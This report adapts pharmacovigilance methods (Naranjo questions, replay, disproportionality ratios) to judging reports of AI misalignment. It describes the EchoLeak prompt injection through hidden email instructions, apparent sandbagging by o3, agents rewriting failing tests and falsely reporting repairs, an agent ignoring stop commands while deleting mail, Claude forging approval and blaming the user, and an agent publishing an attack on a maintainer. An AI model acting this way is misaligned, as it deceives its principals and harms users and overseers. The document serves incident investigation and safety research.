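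A public account of an incident may not be enough to show whether an AI system was misaligned. In the case of EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private information. Ezell and colleagues point out that two explanations fit the public information. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from its user's requests, which would be a mistake. Or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway, which is closer to misalignment.

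A reasoning trace, the text many models write before they answer or act, could help decide between these explanations. In one test that Ezell and colleagues cite, an OpenAI agent's trace included a plan to skip the tests of its code. But a trace does not always reflect the process that led to the action, and training that penalises suspicious traces can teach a model to hide its misbehaviour. An incriminating trace is therefore stronger evidence than an innocent one.

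Investigators can also clarify the instructions and see whether the behaviour stops. *Why did my model do that?* describes this test on o3, an OpenAI model that appeared to underperform on purpose (sandbagging). Two separate edits clarified what the user wanted without ordering the model to stop. Each edit eliminated the apparent sandbagging, which suggested that o3 had been confused.

Critics replied that an edit can remove a behaviour without revealing its motive, and that other evidence suggested o3 was underperforming so that its developer would deploy it. One of the researchers then said that confusion was consistent with all the evidence, but conceded that the case was "far from conclusive". The same researcher warned against relying on what a model writes when shown a transcript afterwards. Investigators could give o3 another model's transcript, say it was o3's own, and get deceptive-sounding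 reasoning unrelated to o3's conduct.

### Adapting the Naranjo questions

The table adapts the ten Naranjo questions to misalignment reports. The mapping is an illustration, and nobody has tested whether raters would agree when using it.

| Naranjo question | Version for a misalignment report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Previous conclusive reports | Have investigators already traced this behaviour to this model? | Carries over |
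| 2. Event after the drug | Does the log show the model taking the action, and what did it receive just before? | Changes |
| 3. Improvement after stopping | Did the behaviour stop when someone swapped the model or removed an instruction? | Changes |
| 4. Return on rechallenge | Does the behaviour recur when the same model runs again from the recorded context? | Changes |
| 5. Other causes | Could the prompt, the tools or the user explain it? | Carries over |
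| 6. Return on placebo | Does a different model do the same in the same context? | Changes |
| 7. Toxic concentration | None | Drops out |
| 8. Dose | Does the behaviour become more frequent as a suspected trigger gets stronger? | Changes |
| 9. Earlier reaction in the same patient | Has the same deployment misbehaved in a similar way before? | Changes |
| 10. Objective evidence | Does a log, share link or outside record confirm the act? | Carries over, but comes first |
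| None | Did the model have clear instructions and the ability to follow them, and did it conceal what it did? | Added |

Question 1 applies here too, and the reports must still be conclusive. Twenty similar screenshots don't count if nobody has investigated any of them. Laboratory findings count for less if the test pushed the model towards misconduct. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report this criticism of some experiments.

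Question 2 is of little use in its original form because a model can act only after someone starts it. What the model read just before the act is more informative, since a web page with hidden instructions or an error message from a tool may explain the act.

Dechallenge, in question 3, takes two forms with opposite implications. Swapping the model is like stopping a drug, and if the behaviour then ends, the model becomes more suspect. Removing an instruction keeps the model but removes a rival cause. If Grok stopped raising South Africa after xAI removed the suspect line from its prompt, that would implicate the line rather than the model.

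The counterpart of rechallenge is replay, which is explained more fully below. Question 5, about other possible causes, is still the most important and probably the hardest to answer. Drug raters disagreed most on this question, and assessors of AI incidents must also consider that people may be lying.

For question 6, a different model in the same context serves as the placebo. If three other models also rewrite the failing test, the context is probably enough to produce the behaviour. This does not rule out a fault in the original model, because developers use similar data and methods and their models may share the fault. A model swap should count only once, under question 3 if someone made it in live use and under question 6 if an investigator made it in a replay.

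Question 7 has no good equivalent. Measurements of a model's internal activity come closest. Anthropic tested tools for reading this activity in its study of CHIVE, a system for finding out which prompt edits change a model's behaviour. Other AI agents had to judge whether a given edit would change the behaviour, and those with the tools did no better than one that saw only the transcript. The study didn't test whether such tools can detect misalignment, but it gives no reason to award a point for them yet.

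A model has no dose to increase, so for question 8 a developer can instead make an instruction more forceful or a deadline tighter. If the model then misbehaves more often, that is evidence that the instruction or deadline is a trigger. For question 9, the "patient" is the deployment, meaning a particular combination of prompt, tools and user. A patient's previous reaction to the same drug counts against the drug, but if a deployment has misbehaved with two unrelated models, the deployment becomes a more likely cause than the model.

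Question 10 should come first, because the other answers are useless if the transcript is forged. The final row is new because the Naranjo scale is used only to judge what caused an event, and a drug can't misunderstand instructions as a model can.

The table assigns no points to answers because Naranjo and colleagues chose their weights for drug reactions, and nobody has a comparable set of AI incidents with known causes from which to derive new weights. Assessors can instead answer "yes", "no" or "unknown" and give their evidence, which at least keeps an unanswered question from being mistaken for evidence against misalignment.

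### Replay and its limits

To replay an incident, a developer restores everything the model had received until just before the act and lets the same version continue with the same settings. The tools run in a sealed-off copy of the original system, so the model cannot delete or send anything real.

In the invented software firm's case, the model rewrote a failing test and then described the program as repaired. Suppose the model rewrites the test in 20 of 50 replays, but in only 2 of another 50 after the developer adds a sentence stating that the test is correct. The model had probably misread the test as faulty, although the added sentence may also have acted as a warning. If the count had stayed near 20, a misreading would have been a poor explanation, and the false final message would have looked more suspicious.

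Rechallenge usually gives a doctor a single yes or no, but a developer can easily replay an AI interaction many times, measure how often the behavior recurs, and compare that rate across models and prompts.

The rate is only as good as the number of replays. If the behaviour occurs with probability p in each independent replay, the chance of seeing none in n replays is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 50 replays, the highest rate still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence satisfies:

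(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

Fifty replays without a recurrence therefore allow a true rate of about 6%. Dividing 3 by the number of replays gives nearly the same answer. Anthropic's CHIVE takes 30 samples for each prompt, and 30 clean samples would allow a rate of almost 10%. A developer needs about 300 clean replays to bring the limit down to 1%, and about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%. If a similar situation arose 100,000 times a month with a popular model, a 1% rate would produce about a thousand incidents.

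Replays that don't reproduce the behavior do not discredit the original report. Users report the run that went wrong and ignore the thousands that went well, so the behavior may be real but rare. The result also depends on where the replay starts. If it starts after the model has written that it will change the test, most runs will probably follow that plan, and the count will be weak evidence of how often the model makes such a plan.

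Missing context can make it impossible to replay an incident exactly. The agent may have read a web page that has since changed, or used a tool whose state nobody saved, such as the contents of a shopping basket. An investigator can fill the gaps with guesses, but the results then describe a similar incident rather than the original.

Developers also update models and withdraw old ones, so a replay on a newer version may fail to reproduce the behaviour only because an update removed it. Investigators need the version that was running at the time, just as a rechallenge should use the original tablet and not a reformulated one.

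Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, can distort the rate in either direction. Shaffer Shane and colleagues warn that models may adjust their behaviour once they infer they are in a test, which could make a replay show less misconduct than real use. But according to *Extending performative misalignment*, a LessWrong post, models can also infer what a user expects from a prompt and adjust their output to win approval. A model that detects an investigator looking for misconduct might therefore misbehave, which would raise the rate.

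An exact replay avoids part of this problem. If the model receives the same input as before, it cannot tell the replay from the original, and its next step should have the same probabilities. Investigators introduce clues when they replace real names with obvious placeholders, reconstruct lost messages or simulate the tools' responses to later steps. They can search the reasoning traces for remarks about testing, but the model may notice a test without mentioning it. The model may also have mistaken the original situation for a test, and an exact replay would then reproduce that error.

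### The matplotlib incident

Matplotlib is a free Python library for drawing charts, downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, closed a proposed code change from an account called MJ Rathbun. The project requires a human to understand each contribution, and Shambaugh had set this task aside for beginners. The account belonged to an AI agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run such agents on their own computers.

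A post of about 1,100 words, dated 11 February, then appeared on the agent's blog, accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes how the post combined research into his past contributions with invented details. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a comment that the agent left under the rejected code, linking to the post. The agent later published an apology.

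An anonymous operator eventually came forward, and Shambaugh published their account. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" meant to fix bugs in scientific software. They claimed to have sent it mostly short replies such as "you respond, dont ask me", and denied ordering an attack or reading the post in advance. The statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The context suggests that the operator left out a "not", but as written the line means the opposite.

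The operator also supplied the agent's "soul document", a text file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality and that the agent can edit. The file called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down if it was right, and also not to be "an asshole". The operator did not know when some of the combative lines were added.

The adapted questions give the following result.

| Question | Public evidence | Answer |
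|---|---|---|
| 1. Earlier investigated cases | Nobody has identified the model that wrote the post | Unknown |
| 2. Act by the model | Activity at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, with the post 8 hours in | Probably |
| 3. Swap or removed instruction | The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, but no controlled change preceded this | Unclear |
| 4. Replay | No published replay | Unknown |
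| 5. Other causes | Operator, soul document or material the agent had read | Yes, plausible |
| 6. Different model, same context | No published comparison | Unknown |
| 8. Stronger trigger | No published comparison | Unknown |
| 9. Similar earlier behaviour | No other attack in Shambaugh's account | Probably not |
| 10. Outside record | Public posts and activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the code | Yes |
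| Added: clarity, ability, concealment | Conflicting instructions, but an openly published post | Unclear |

The best evidence for question 2 is the GitHub activity data, which Shambaugh analysed and published for others to check. Few people could keep up such a pattern of activity for 59 hours, but the pattern shows only that software was running. The operator could have typed an instruction at any point, and Shambaugh acknowledges that the data don't rule this out.

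He later estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. He supports the first explanation by citing the speed of the work, the difference in style between the agent's posts and the operator's, and the lack of further attacks. But the operator is anonymous, waited six days to come forward and could have invented the soul document. These estimates come from the person the post attacked, though he discusses the evidence on both sides in unusual detail.

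The 75% includes the possibility that the operator wrote a combative soul document and the model followed it, so it is not a probability of misalignment. In that case, the attack might have been a predictable result of the instructions. But the operator had asked for bug fixes, and the model's developer may well have trained it to refuse personal attacks. Shambaugh argues that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse such a request on their own websites. Without knowing which model wrote the post, an assessor cannot say whose intentions it violated. The agent linked to its attack, so the incident does not fit the usual definition of scheming, which requires a model to pursue misaligned goals covertly.

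By WHO-UMC standards the case is "possible" at most, because other causes could also explain it. The public record cannot supply the answers that might change this rating:

- which model wrote the post, and in which version;
- what the soul document contained at that moment, and who had written each line;
- every message the operator sent before publication;
- the agent's reasoning trace and the material it had read, including anything from Moltbook.

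OpenClaw's design makes this information hard to recover. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* explains that the software keeps its data on the user's computer, without a central server, and works with models from several companies. The operator said they had switched between models from different providers, so no single company had a complete record of the agent's activity. The agent's own explanations can't supply the missing information, because in one comment it attributed its guidance to an operator and also claimed to have deployed itself.

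### What a gradable report contains

Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report include some information from the start, and that developers and the businesses that deploy their models keep the more sensitive material for investigators. The table summarizes their proposals.

| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | A redacted log, or the parts of it that are not sensitive | All inputs and outputs of the model and the scaffolding, including reasoning traces, with timestamps |
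| System | Exact model and system version, settings such as temperature, and links to public documentation | Training and design documents, change logs, scaffolding code and access to the same version |
| Tools | Name, version, possible actions, access requirements and instructions for use | Each attempted action, the response, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

Some questions need only part of this material. A share link and the full conversation may be enough to check that a record is authentic and to look for an obvious trigger. Testing other causes fairly also requires the system prompt and everything the agent read. Replay requires the complete input, the exact model version and the state of the tools. A redacted log can't be replayed exactly, so someone has to keep the original even if the public never sees it.

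Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, would also keep a record of organisational decisions, such as design changes after release, safeguards and approvals. If a company had widened an agent's permissions the day before an incident, that record might explain more than the transcript. They note that AI companies have no standard for what to monitor and report, and that businesses deploying a model may not be able to see all the context its users provide.

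Most users cannot supply the information in the right-hand column, and the companies that have it may not keep it for long. Ezell and colleagues found in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage entirely. If the model behind the matplotlib post came from a provider with a 30-day limit, the provider may have deleted the logs by mid-March. A user who has only a screenshot can still help by sending the developer the time, the model's name and any conversation ID before the logs are deleted.

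## Counting drug reports with disproportionality statistics

Large drug databases hold millions of reports, too many for assessors to judge one at a time, so regulators also use report counts to choose which groups of reports assessors should read. The usual method is disproportionality analysis, which compares shares of reports rather than totals.

### Why regulators compare shares

A database of spontaneous reports cannot show what fraction of the people who take a drug suffer a given side effect, because it leaves out people who had no side effects and people who fell ill but never reported it. Twelve reports might represent twelve illnesses among a million patients or several hundred among ten thousand.

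Comparing shares avoids part of this difficulty. Suppose N people take a drug. On average, each suffers r episodes of pancreatitis and R adverse events of any kind, and doctors and patients report a fraction f of all events. Pancreatitis then makes up this share of the drug's reports:

(N × r × f) / (N × R × f) = r / R

Both unknowns, N and f, cancel out. In practice people report some events more readily than others. If they do so to the same extent for every drug, that difference also disappears when an analyst divides one drug's share by the share for other drugs. (The developer of an AI model may know N from its usage records, but it will rarely know f.)

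R does not cancel out. A drug that causes few other complaints has a small R, so pancreatitis can make up a large share of its reports even if the drug carries no special risk of it. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) therefore warns against reading the results as measures of risk or using them to compare the safety of two drugs.

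### The two-by-two table

In a hypothetical database of 100,000 reports, 400 concern a new diabetes drug, and 12 of those mention acute pancreatitis. Analysts sort the reports into four cells by whether they concern the drug and whether they mention pancreatitis.

| | Pancreatitis | Other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New diabetes drug | a = 12 | b = 388 | 400 |
| All other drugs | c = 588 | d = 99,012 | 99,600 |
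| Total | 600 | 99,400 | 100,000 |

Pancreatitis appears in 600 of the 100,000 reports, or 0.6%. If it had no connection with the drug, about 0.6% of the drug's 400 reports should mention it:

expected count = 400 × 600 / 100,000 = 2.4

The database contains 12 such reports, five times the expected number. This comparison assumes that the other reports cover a mix of drugs, most of which do not cause pancreatitis.

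The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the event's share of the drug's reports by its share of all other reports:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 3.0% / 0.59% = 5.1

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares, so it compares pancreatitis reports with reports of everything else:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (12 × 99,012) / (388 × 588) = 5.2

The two ratios are close because pancreatitis makes up only a small part of the reports in each row. Analysts usually give the ROR with a 95% confidence interval:

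exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

Here the interval runs from 2.9 to 9.3. The term 1/a, or 1/12, makes up about 95% of the sum under the square root. A few more reports of pancreatitis with this drug would therefore narrow the interval, but another million reports on other drugs would hardly narrow it.

### Shrinkage when counts are small

The information component (IC) is the base-2 logarithm of the observed count divided by the expected count. A value of 0 means that the database contains as many reports as expected, and each additional unit means twice as many. For the diabetes drug, log₂(12 / 2.4) is 2.3. A common version adds 0.5 to both counts:

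IC = log₂[(12 + 0.5) / (2.4 + 0.5)] = 2.1

The added 0.5 matters most when there are few reports. Suppose a rarely used drug has one report of a rare event and the expected count is 0.05. The raw ratio is 20, four times the diabetes drug's, although it depends on a single report. Adding 0.5 to both counts reduces it to 2.7. The same adjustment lowers the diabetes drug's ratio only from 5.0 to 4.3, and if that drug's observed and expected counts were both ten times larger, the adjusted ratio would be 4.9. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls ratios towards 1.

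The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) also uses shrinkage, but the whole database determines how much, so the EBGM can't be calculated from the four cells alone. A program first calculates the observed-to-expected ratio for every pair of drug and event. It then estimates how widely the true ratios vary across all pairs. Finally, it combines that overall pattern with the count for one pair to get a range of plausible ratios, and the EBGM is their geometric mean.

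Published formulas are sometimes mislabeled. *Pharmacovigilance study on old drugs repurposed for rare diseases across different indications*, which examines the drug fenfluramine, gives the plain observed-to-expected ratio as the formula for the EBGM. That formula involves no shrinkage, so it yields 5.0 for the diabetes drug and 20 for the single report.

### The usual thresholds

Analysts flag a drug-event pair when its statistics pass preset thresholds. Specialists call this statistical flag a signal of disproportionate reporting, but assessors still have to read the reports and validate it. The table compares the diabetes drug's statistics with the thresholds that Cutroneo and colleagues list. Chi-square measures how far the four counts depart from those expected if drug and event were unconnected. If they were unconnected, a value of 4 or more would arise by chance less than one time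 in twenty.

| Measure | Usual threshold | Diabetes drug | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with chi-square at least 4 and at least 3 reports | 5.1, with chi-square 34.9 and 12 reports | Yes |
| ROR | Lower 95% limit above 1, with at least 3 reports (sometimes 5) | Lower limit 2.9, with 12 reports | Yes |
| IC | Lower 95% limit above 0 | Lower limit about 1.2 | Yes |
| EBGM | Lower limit of the 90% interval at least 2 | Requires the whole database | Unknown |

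The rarely used drug with one report falls below the minimum count for the PRR and the ROR. It also fails the IC test, because the lower limit is well below 0 even though the estimate is positive.

To reduce false alarms, the fenfluramine study treats a pair as positive only if it passes all four tests. This rule excludes some weak pairs, but the tests all use the same counts, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and a mistake in the counts affects all four.

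### How well the methods perform

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) lists three measures of how well a screening system works. Sensitivity is the proportion of real adverse reactions the system flags. Positive predictive value is the proportion of flags that correspond to real reactions. The third measure is the time the system takes to flag a reaction.

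Even a sensitive system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a regulator screens 10,000 drug-reaction pairs, of which 100 are real reactions, and the system flags 60 of the real ones, a sensitivity of 60%. If chance pushes 2.5% of the other 9,900 pairs over the threshold, the system also raises about 250 false flags. Only 60 of about 310 flags, or 19%, are then correct. Stricter thresholds would reduce the false alarms, but they would also delay or prevent the detection of some real reactions.

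To measure how well these statistics perform, researchers compile a reference set of known reactions and rerun the analysis on the database as it stood in earlier months. One comparison tested 15 algorithms on 220 products in seven databases, four of them run by companies. The European Medicines Agency concludes from this work that the choice of statistic matters much less than the choice of thresholds. It favours combining a threshold on the lower confidence limit with a minimum number of reports. If there are too many false alarms, it recommends raising the minimum number of reports, because a higher threshold for the ratio could miss reactions that the drug makes only slightly more common.

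Performance also depends on which reports and drugs the analyst counts. The agency reports that analysing subgroups separately, such as age groups or regions, improved both sensitivity and positive predictive value in large international databases, but may not help in small ones. Flags are less likely to be correct for drugs that have long been on the market. The agency therefore advises each organisation to test its system on its own database and to repeat the test as the mix of drugs and reports changes.

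Statistical screening can save a lot of time. In one test, an empirical Bayes method flagged 87% of the reference signals that had more than three reports, on average 15.8 months before a pharmacovigilance committee investigated them. Because the reference set included only signals that had eventually reached the committee, the test could not measure how many reactions both the committee and the algorithm had missed.

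Disproportionality works best for rare events that medicines often cause, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend healthcare databases for heart disease and cancer. These illnesses are common without any drug, so doctors are less likely to suspect a drug and report the case.

### When the counts mislead

Duplicate reports alone can trigger a flag. The Belgian woman who took the migraine tablet was the subject of three reports, which is enough to meet a three-report minimum, even though only one person was ill. If the diabetes drug's 12 reports covered only 8 patients, its PRR would fall from 5.1 to 3.4.

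*Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide* started with 21,645,384 records from the US Food and Drug Administration's database and removed 3,363,487 of them, about 16%, by keeping one record for each case number. This removes repeated versions of the same case, but it cannot detect when a doctor and a patient report the same illness under two case numbers. According to Cutroneo and colleagues, no method of finding duplicates is a gold standard, so analysts should also look for them when they read the cases.

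Because the PRR compares shares of reports, it corrects for publicity that increases reporting of all a drug's problems equally, but not for publicity that increases reporting of one problem. If news coverage doubled reporting of every problem with the diabetes drug, the database would contain 24 pancreatitis reports among 800, and the PRR would stay at 5.1. If the coverage doubled only the pancreatitis reports, there would be 24 among 412, and the PRR would rise to 9.9 even though no more people had fallen ill.

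Publicity about one drug can also increase reports for similar drugs. After the withdrawal of cerivastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, reports of serious muscle breakdown also increased for other statins. Analysts who suspect this effect can compare the statistics from before and after the publicity. A rise that begins only after a warning is weaker evidence than one that began before it. Cutroneo and colleagues note that recent studies have found that publicity is less of a problem for signal detection than experts used to think.

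Masking occurs when many reports of an event for one drug hide a signal for another. Suppose an older drug, well known to cause pancreatitis, accounts for 400 of the 588 pancreatitis reports in the comparison group and 2,000 of the group's reports overall. Removing it leaves 188 pancreatitis reports among 97,600, and the diabetes drug's PRR rises from 5.1 to 15.6. For a drug with 4 pancreatitis reports among 400, the PRR would rise from 1.7, which is below the threshold, to 5.2.

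A drug's own reports can have the same effect. If patients sent in 400 extra reports of nausea with the diabetes drug, pancreatitis would fall from 3% of the drug's reports to 1.5%, and the PRR would fall to 2.5. The absence of a flag is therefore poor evidence of safety. An unusually low ratio is also poor evidence that a drug prevents an illness, because people may report that illness less often with that drug.

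The illness that a drug treats can also cause the event. Diabetes itself raises the risk of pancreatitis, so reports for any diabetes drug may mention pancreatitis more often than usual. An analyst can allow for this by comparing the drug only with other diabetes drugs. If 125 of their 5,000 reports (2.5%) mention pancreatitis, the new drug's PRR falls to 1.2 with a lower limit of 0.7, too low for a flag.

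That result would be reassuring only if the other diabetes drugs did not cause pancreatitis. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of a cancer drug that damages the heart, which might not be flagged in a comparison with other cancer drugs because many of them damage the heart too. They recommend comparing a drug with the whole database first and using narrower comparisons as a check. Medicines that patients take together cause a similar problem. A blood pressure drug can appear to cause low blood sugar if many people who take it also take diabetes drugs.

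### The READUS-PV reporting guideline

These choices matter because an analyst can often produce or remove a flag by changing the comparison group. Yet more than 75% of published disproportionality studies omit details that readers need to understand or repeat the work, and more than two thirds overinterpret their results. Both figures appear in *The Reporting of a Disproportionality Analysis for Drug Safety Signal Detection* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024), which presents the READUS-PV reporting guideline.

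Thirty-four experts from universities, drug companies and regulators developed the guideline. They proposed items in a survey, voted on them in two rounds and settled the wording at an online meeting, where each decision needed at least 80% support. The result is a checklist of 32 recommendations under 14 headings, with a further 12 recommendations for abstracts. Researchers should report, among other things:

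- why they did the analysis, and why a database of case reports can answer the question;
- the database, the date on which they extracted the data, and how they cleaned it;
- how they grouped drugs and events, and which reports they used for comparison;
- the statistic, its threshold, and every result with a confidence interval;
- any additional analyses to check for bias, and any review of individual cases;
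- funding, conflicts of interest, and whether others can obtain the data and code.

The discussion should separate known reactions from new signals and state that disproportionality alone cannot prove causation or measure how often a reaction occurs. A paper on the diabetes drug that followed the checklist would report a PRR of 5.1 against all drugs and 1.2 against other diabetes drugs, so readers could judge which comparison was fairer.

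*The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024), by four members of the READUS-PV group, cites pancreatitis with GLP-1 receptor agonists, a class of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, as a case where disproportionality analyses caused unjustified alarm among doctors. The more recent analysis of these drugs that removed 3.4 million duplicate records includes completed READUS-PV checklists and its computer code, so others can at least examine its methods.

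The guideline covers how to report an analysis, not how to conduct it, so a fully reported study can still use a poor comparison group. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* calls the guideline's value in reducing false positives speculative, because its developers did not test it on published studies. They planned to measure later whether researchers follow the checklist and whether reporting becomes more complete, but neither measurement would show whether false positives become less common.

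### Observed-to-expected analysis of COVID-19 vaccines

Authorities often know how many people have received a vaccine, so they can try to calculate the figure that disproportionality avoids. Observed-to-expected analysis compares the number of reported cases with the number that would have occurred without the vaccine. The expected number depends on the illness's normal rate and on the risk window, the period after a dose in which the vaccine might plausibly cause it:

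expected cases = doses × risk window in years × normal yearly rate

For a hypothetical vaccine with 10 million doses, a 21-day window and an illness that normally affects 10 in 100,000 people a year, the expected number of cases is about 58. If the company has received 52 reports, the ratio of reported to expected cases is 0.9 and there appears to be no excess. If people reported only half of the cases, the true ratio is 1.8, and if they reported a quarter, it is 3.6. Vaccine companies tested both assumptions because they did not know the real reporting rate.

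During the pandemic, the European Medicines Agency required companies to use observed-to-expected analyses to find new signals, in addition to their routine work. Companies had previously used these analyses mainly to examine signals they already had. *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool* (Serradell, Fretta and colleagues, 2025) examined the 2021 minutes of the PRAC, the agency's safety committee, and found that none of the early signals had come from such an analysis and that all had come from individual cases brought to the attention of companies or regulators.

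Employees of Sanofi, Pfizer, Novavax, Moderna and GSK wrote the review. These companies had to produce the analyses, so they have an interest in showing that the work was of little use. However, the minutes are public, so anyone can check where the committee's signals came from.

Raising a signal first is also a hard test for a monthly calculation. A doctor who sees an unusual illness after a vaccination can report it the same day, while the companies sent in their ratios up to 15 days after the end of each month. The minutes record which method raised a signal first, so they cannot show whether the ratios would have revealed the same problems a few months later. The companies also calculated ratios only for illnesses on lists drawn up in advance, and some of the 2021 signals, including a rare clotting disorder, were not on those lists.

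The review did not test disproportionality, which requires neither dose counts nor normal rates of illness, so its findings don't contradict the performance studies described above. Constant news coverage during the pandemic also prompted people to report illnesses after vaccination. Unusual cases may be less likely to attract attention when a little-known drug causes them, and a routine screen could be more useful for such drugs.

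The stronger criticism is about false alarms. In early 2021 some companies' monthly reports covered 45 or more conditions with about 300 estimates, and by late 2023 the number of estimates had doubled. Some ratios were above 1, but Serradell and colleagues report that none led to a confirmed causal link. Companies often had no time to check whether a reported illness met the medical definition, so they counted every report that matched their search terms.

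The choice of search terms could make a ratio meaningless. One regulator asked a company to include sepsis in its search for multisystem inflammatory syndrome, a rare condition that can follow COVID-19. The syndrome affects about 0.5 to 2 in 100,000 children a year after infection, while sepsis affects 300 to 600 in 100,000 adults. If both are counted together, even a large increase in the syndrome could go unnoticed among the sepsis cases.

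A ratio can miss a real reaction, as happened with myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Myocarditis was on the lists from the start, but the first analyses found no increase. Israel's health ministry then noticed cases in young men soon after they received the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. When analysts calculated separate ratios by age and sex, they found a clear excess in younger people, especially males, after the second dose.

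Suppose that 12 of the invented vaccine's 52 reports concern young men. Only 3 cases would be expected in that group, so its ratio is 4. The other 40 reports compare with about 55 expected cases, a ratio of 0.7, perhaps because people did not report every case. The overall ratio of 0.9 hides the excess among young men. An analyst who did not know which group to examine might have to search dozens, which would raise the chance of false alarms.

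Better data also made the method more useful. After several cases of Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis, appeared in trials of the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines, the Netherlands Pharmacovigilance Centre ran an observed-to-expected analysis that counted only medically confirmed cases. The results led to facial paralysis being added as a side effect in the product information for a different type of COVID-19 vaccine.

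## Counting misalignment reports about deployed models

No organisation monitors misalignment across all AI models the way regulators monitor drug side effects, so researchers have had to look for reports where users happen to post them.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, searches the social network X for reports of misalignment. It published its first results in *Scheming in the wild* and continues the count as the Loss of Control Observatory. The UK's AI Security Institute funds the Observatory, according to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

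### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each post had to mention AI, contain a word that suggested misconduct or a shocked reaction, and include an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline posts, then discarded the clearly irrelevant ones. A stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining posts, including the text in screenshots, and scored each out of 9. The team then merged posts about the same event and removed incidents that came from experiments.

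| Stage | Number left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts that passed screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 | 0.5% |
| Separate incidents | 698 | 78% |

A score of 5 requires clear evidence, in a transcript or screenshot, of behaviour that looks like misalignment, concealment or both. Innocent explanations, such as an ordinary error, must also be less plausible than a scheming-related one. A post can still score 5 if the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the source is somewhat doubtful. In WHO-UMC terms, a 5 probably falls between "possible" and "probable".

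Scheming requires both misalignment and concealment, so many of the 698 incidents, which the team calls "scheming-related", may not be scheming. In one, an agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages and ignored several commands to stop, but it did not hide what it was doing. In another, Claude wrote itself a message approving the release of a website, released the site, and then claimed that the user had written the message. This is closer to scheming, although a model can also lose track of who wrote what.

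Most incidents only just reached the threshold of 5. Of the 698, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. The one that scored 8 was the matplotlib incident, which counts as "possible" at most by WHO-UMC standards.

### How far to trust the scores

To check the scoring, two human experts rated 52 posts with the same rubric. Their agreement was 0.70 on a weighted form of kappa, which penalises large differences between scores much more than small ones. The team then tested nine language models against the humans' consensus. Opus 4.6 did best, with 0.77, and gave nearly the same scores each of the three times it rated the posts.

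These are good results for ranking posts, which is what the team designed the scores to do. But counting incidents depends on which side of the threshold each post falls. Weighted kappa hardly penalises a disagreement between raters who score a post 4 and 5, even though that one point decides whether the post counts. If Opus 4.6 had scored every post one point lower, the total would have fallen from 698 to 182.

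False alarms are also a problem because real incidents are so rare among the screened posts. If Opus 4.6 wrongly gave a score of 5 to one irrelevant post in 400, those errors alone would account for about 460 of the 895 high-scoring posts. A test on 52 posts is too small to detect such an error rate, just as 50 clean replays cannot rule out a rare behaviour.

To try to prevent such errors, the team instructed the model to choose the lower of two scores when uncertain, treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors, and mark down the kinds of post that had misled earlier versions. But human reviewers concentrated on the highest-scoring incidents and on particular behaviours. Having people check a few hundred incidents chosen at random from those that scored 5 would give a better idea of how many are real.

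Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their data with the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients can report suspected side effects themselves. Nobody can guarantee that every report in either source is accurate, but regulators still learn from Yellow Card reports collectively. The team suggests that users of the data who need more certainty about an incident contact the person who posted it.

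### The rise from 65 to 319

The first month of the study contained 65 incidents and the last contained 319, or 4.9 times as many. Meanwhile, the number of posts that passed screening rose from 31,159 to 53,449. If the same share of those posts had led to incidents in both months, the last month would have contained about 111:

expected incidents = 53,449 × 65 / 31,159 ≈ 111

observed / expected = 319 / 111 ≈ 2.9

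This is the kind of reporting ratio that regulators use for drugs, with a month in place of the drug. The study itself gives 2.94, apparently because it averages daily shares instead of using monthly totals. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.2 to 3.7, if the incidents are independent.

The ratio of 2.9 is the better figure for anyone who suspects that people simply posted more about AI misconduct. It also implies that if Opus 4.6 produced false alarms at a constant rate, they could account for at most 111 of the 319 incidents, even if every incident in the first month was a false alarm.

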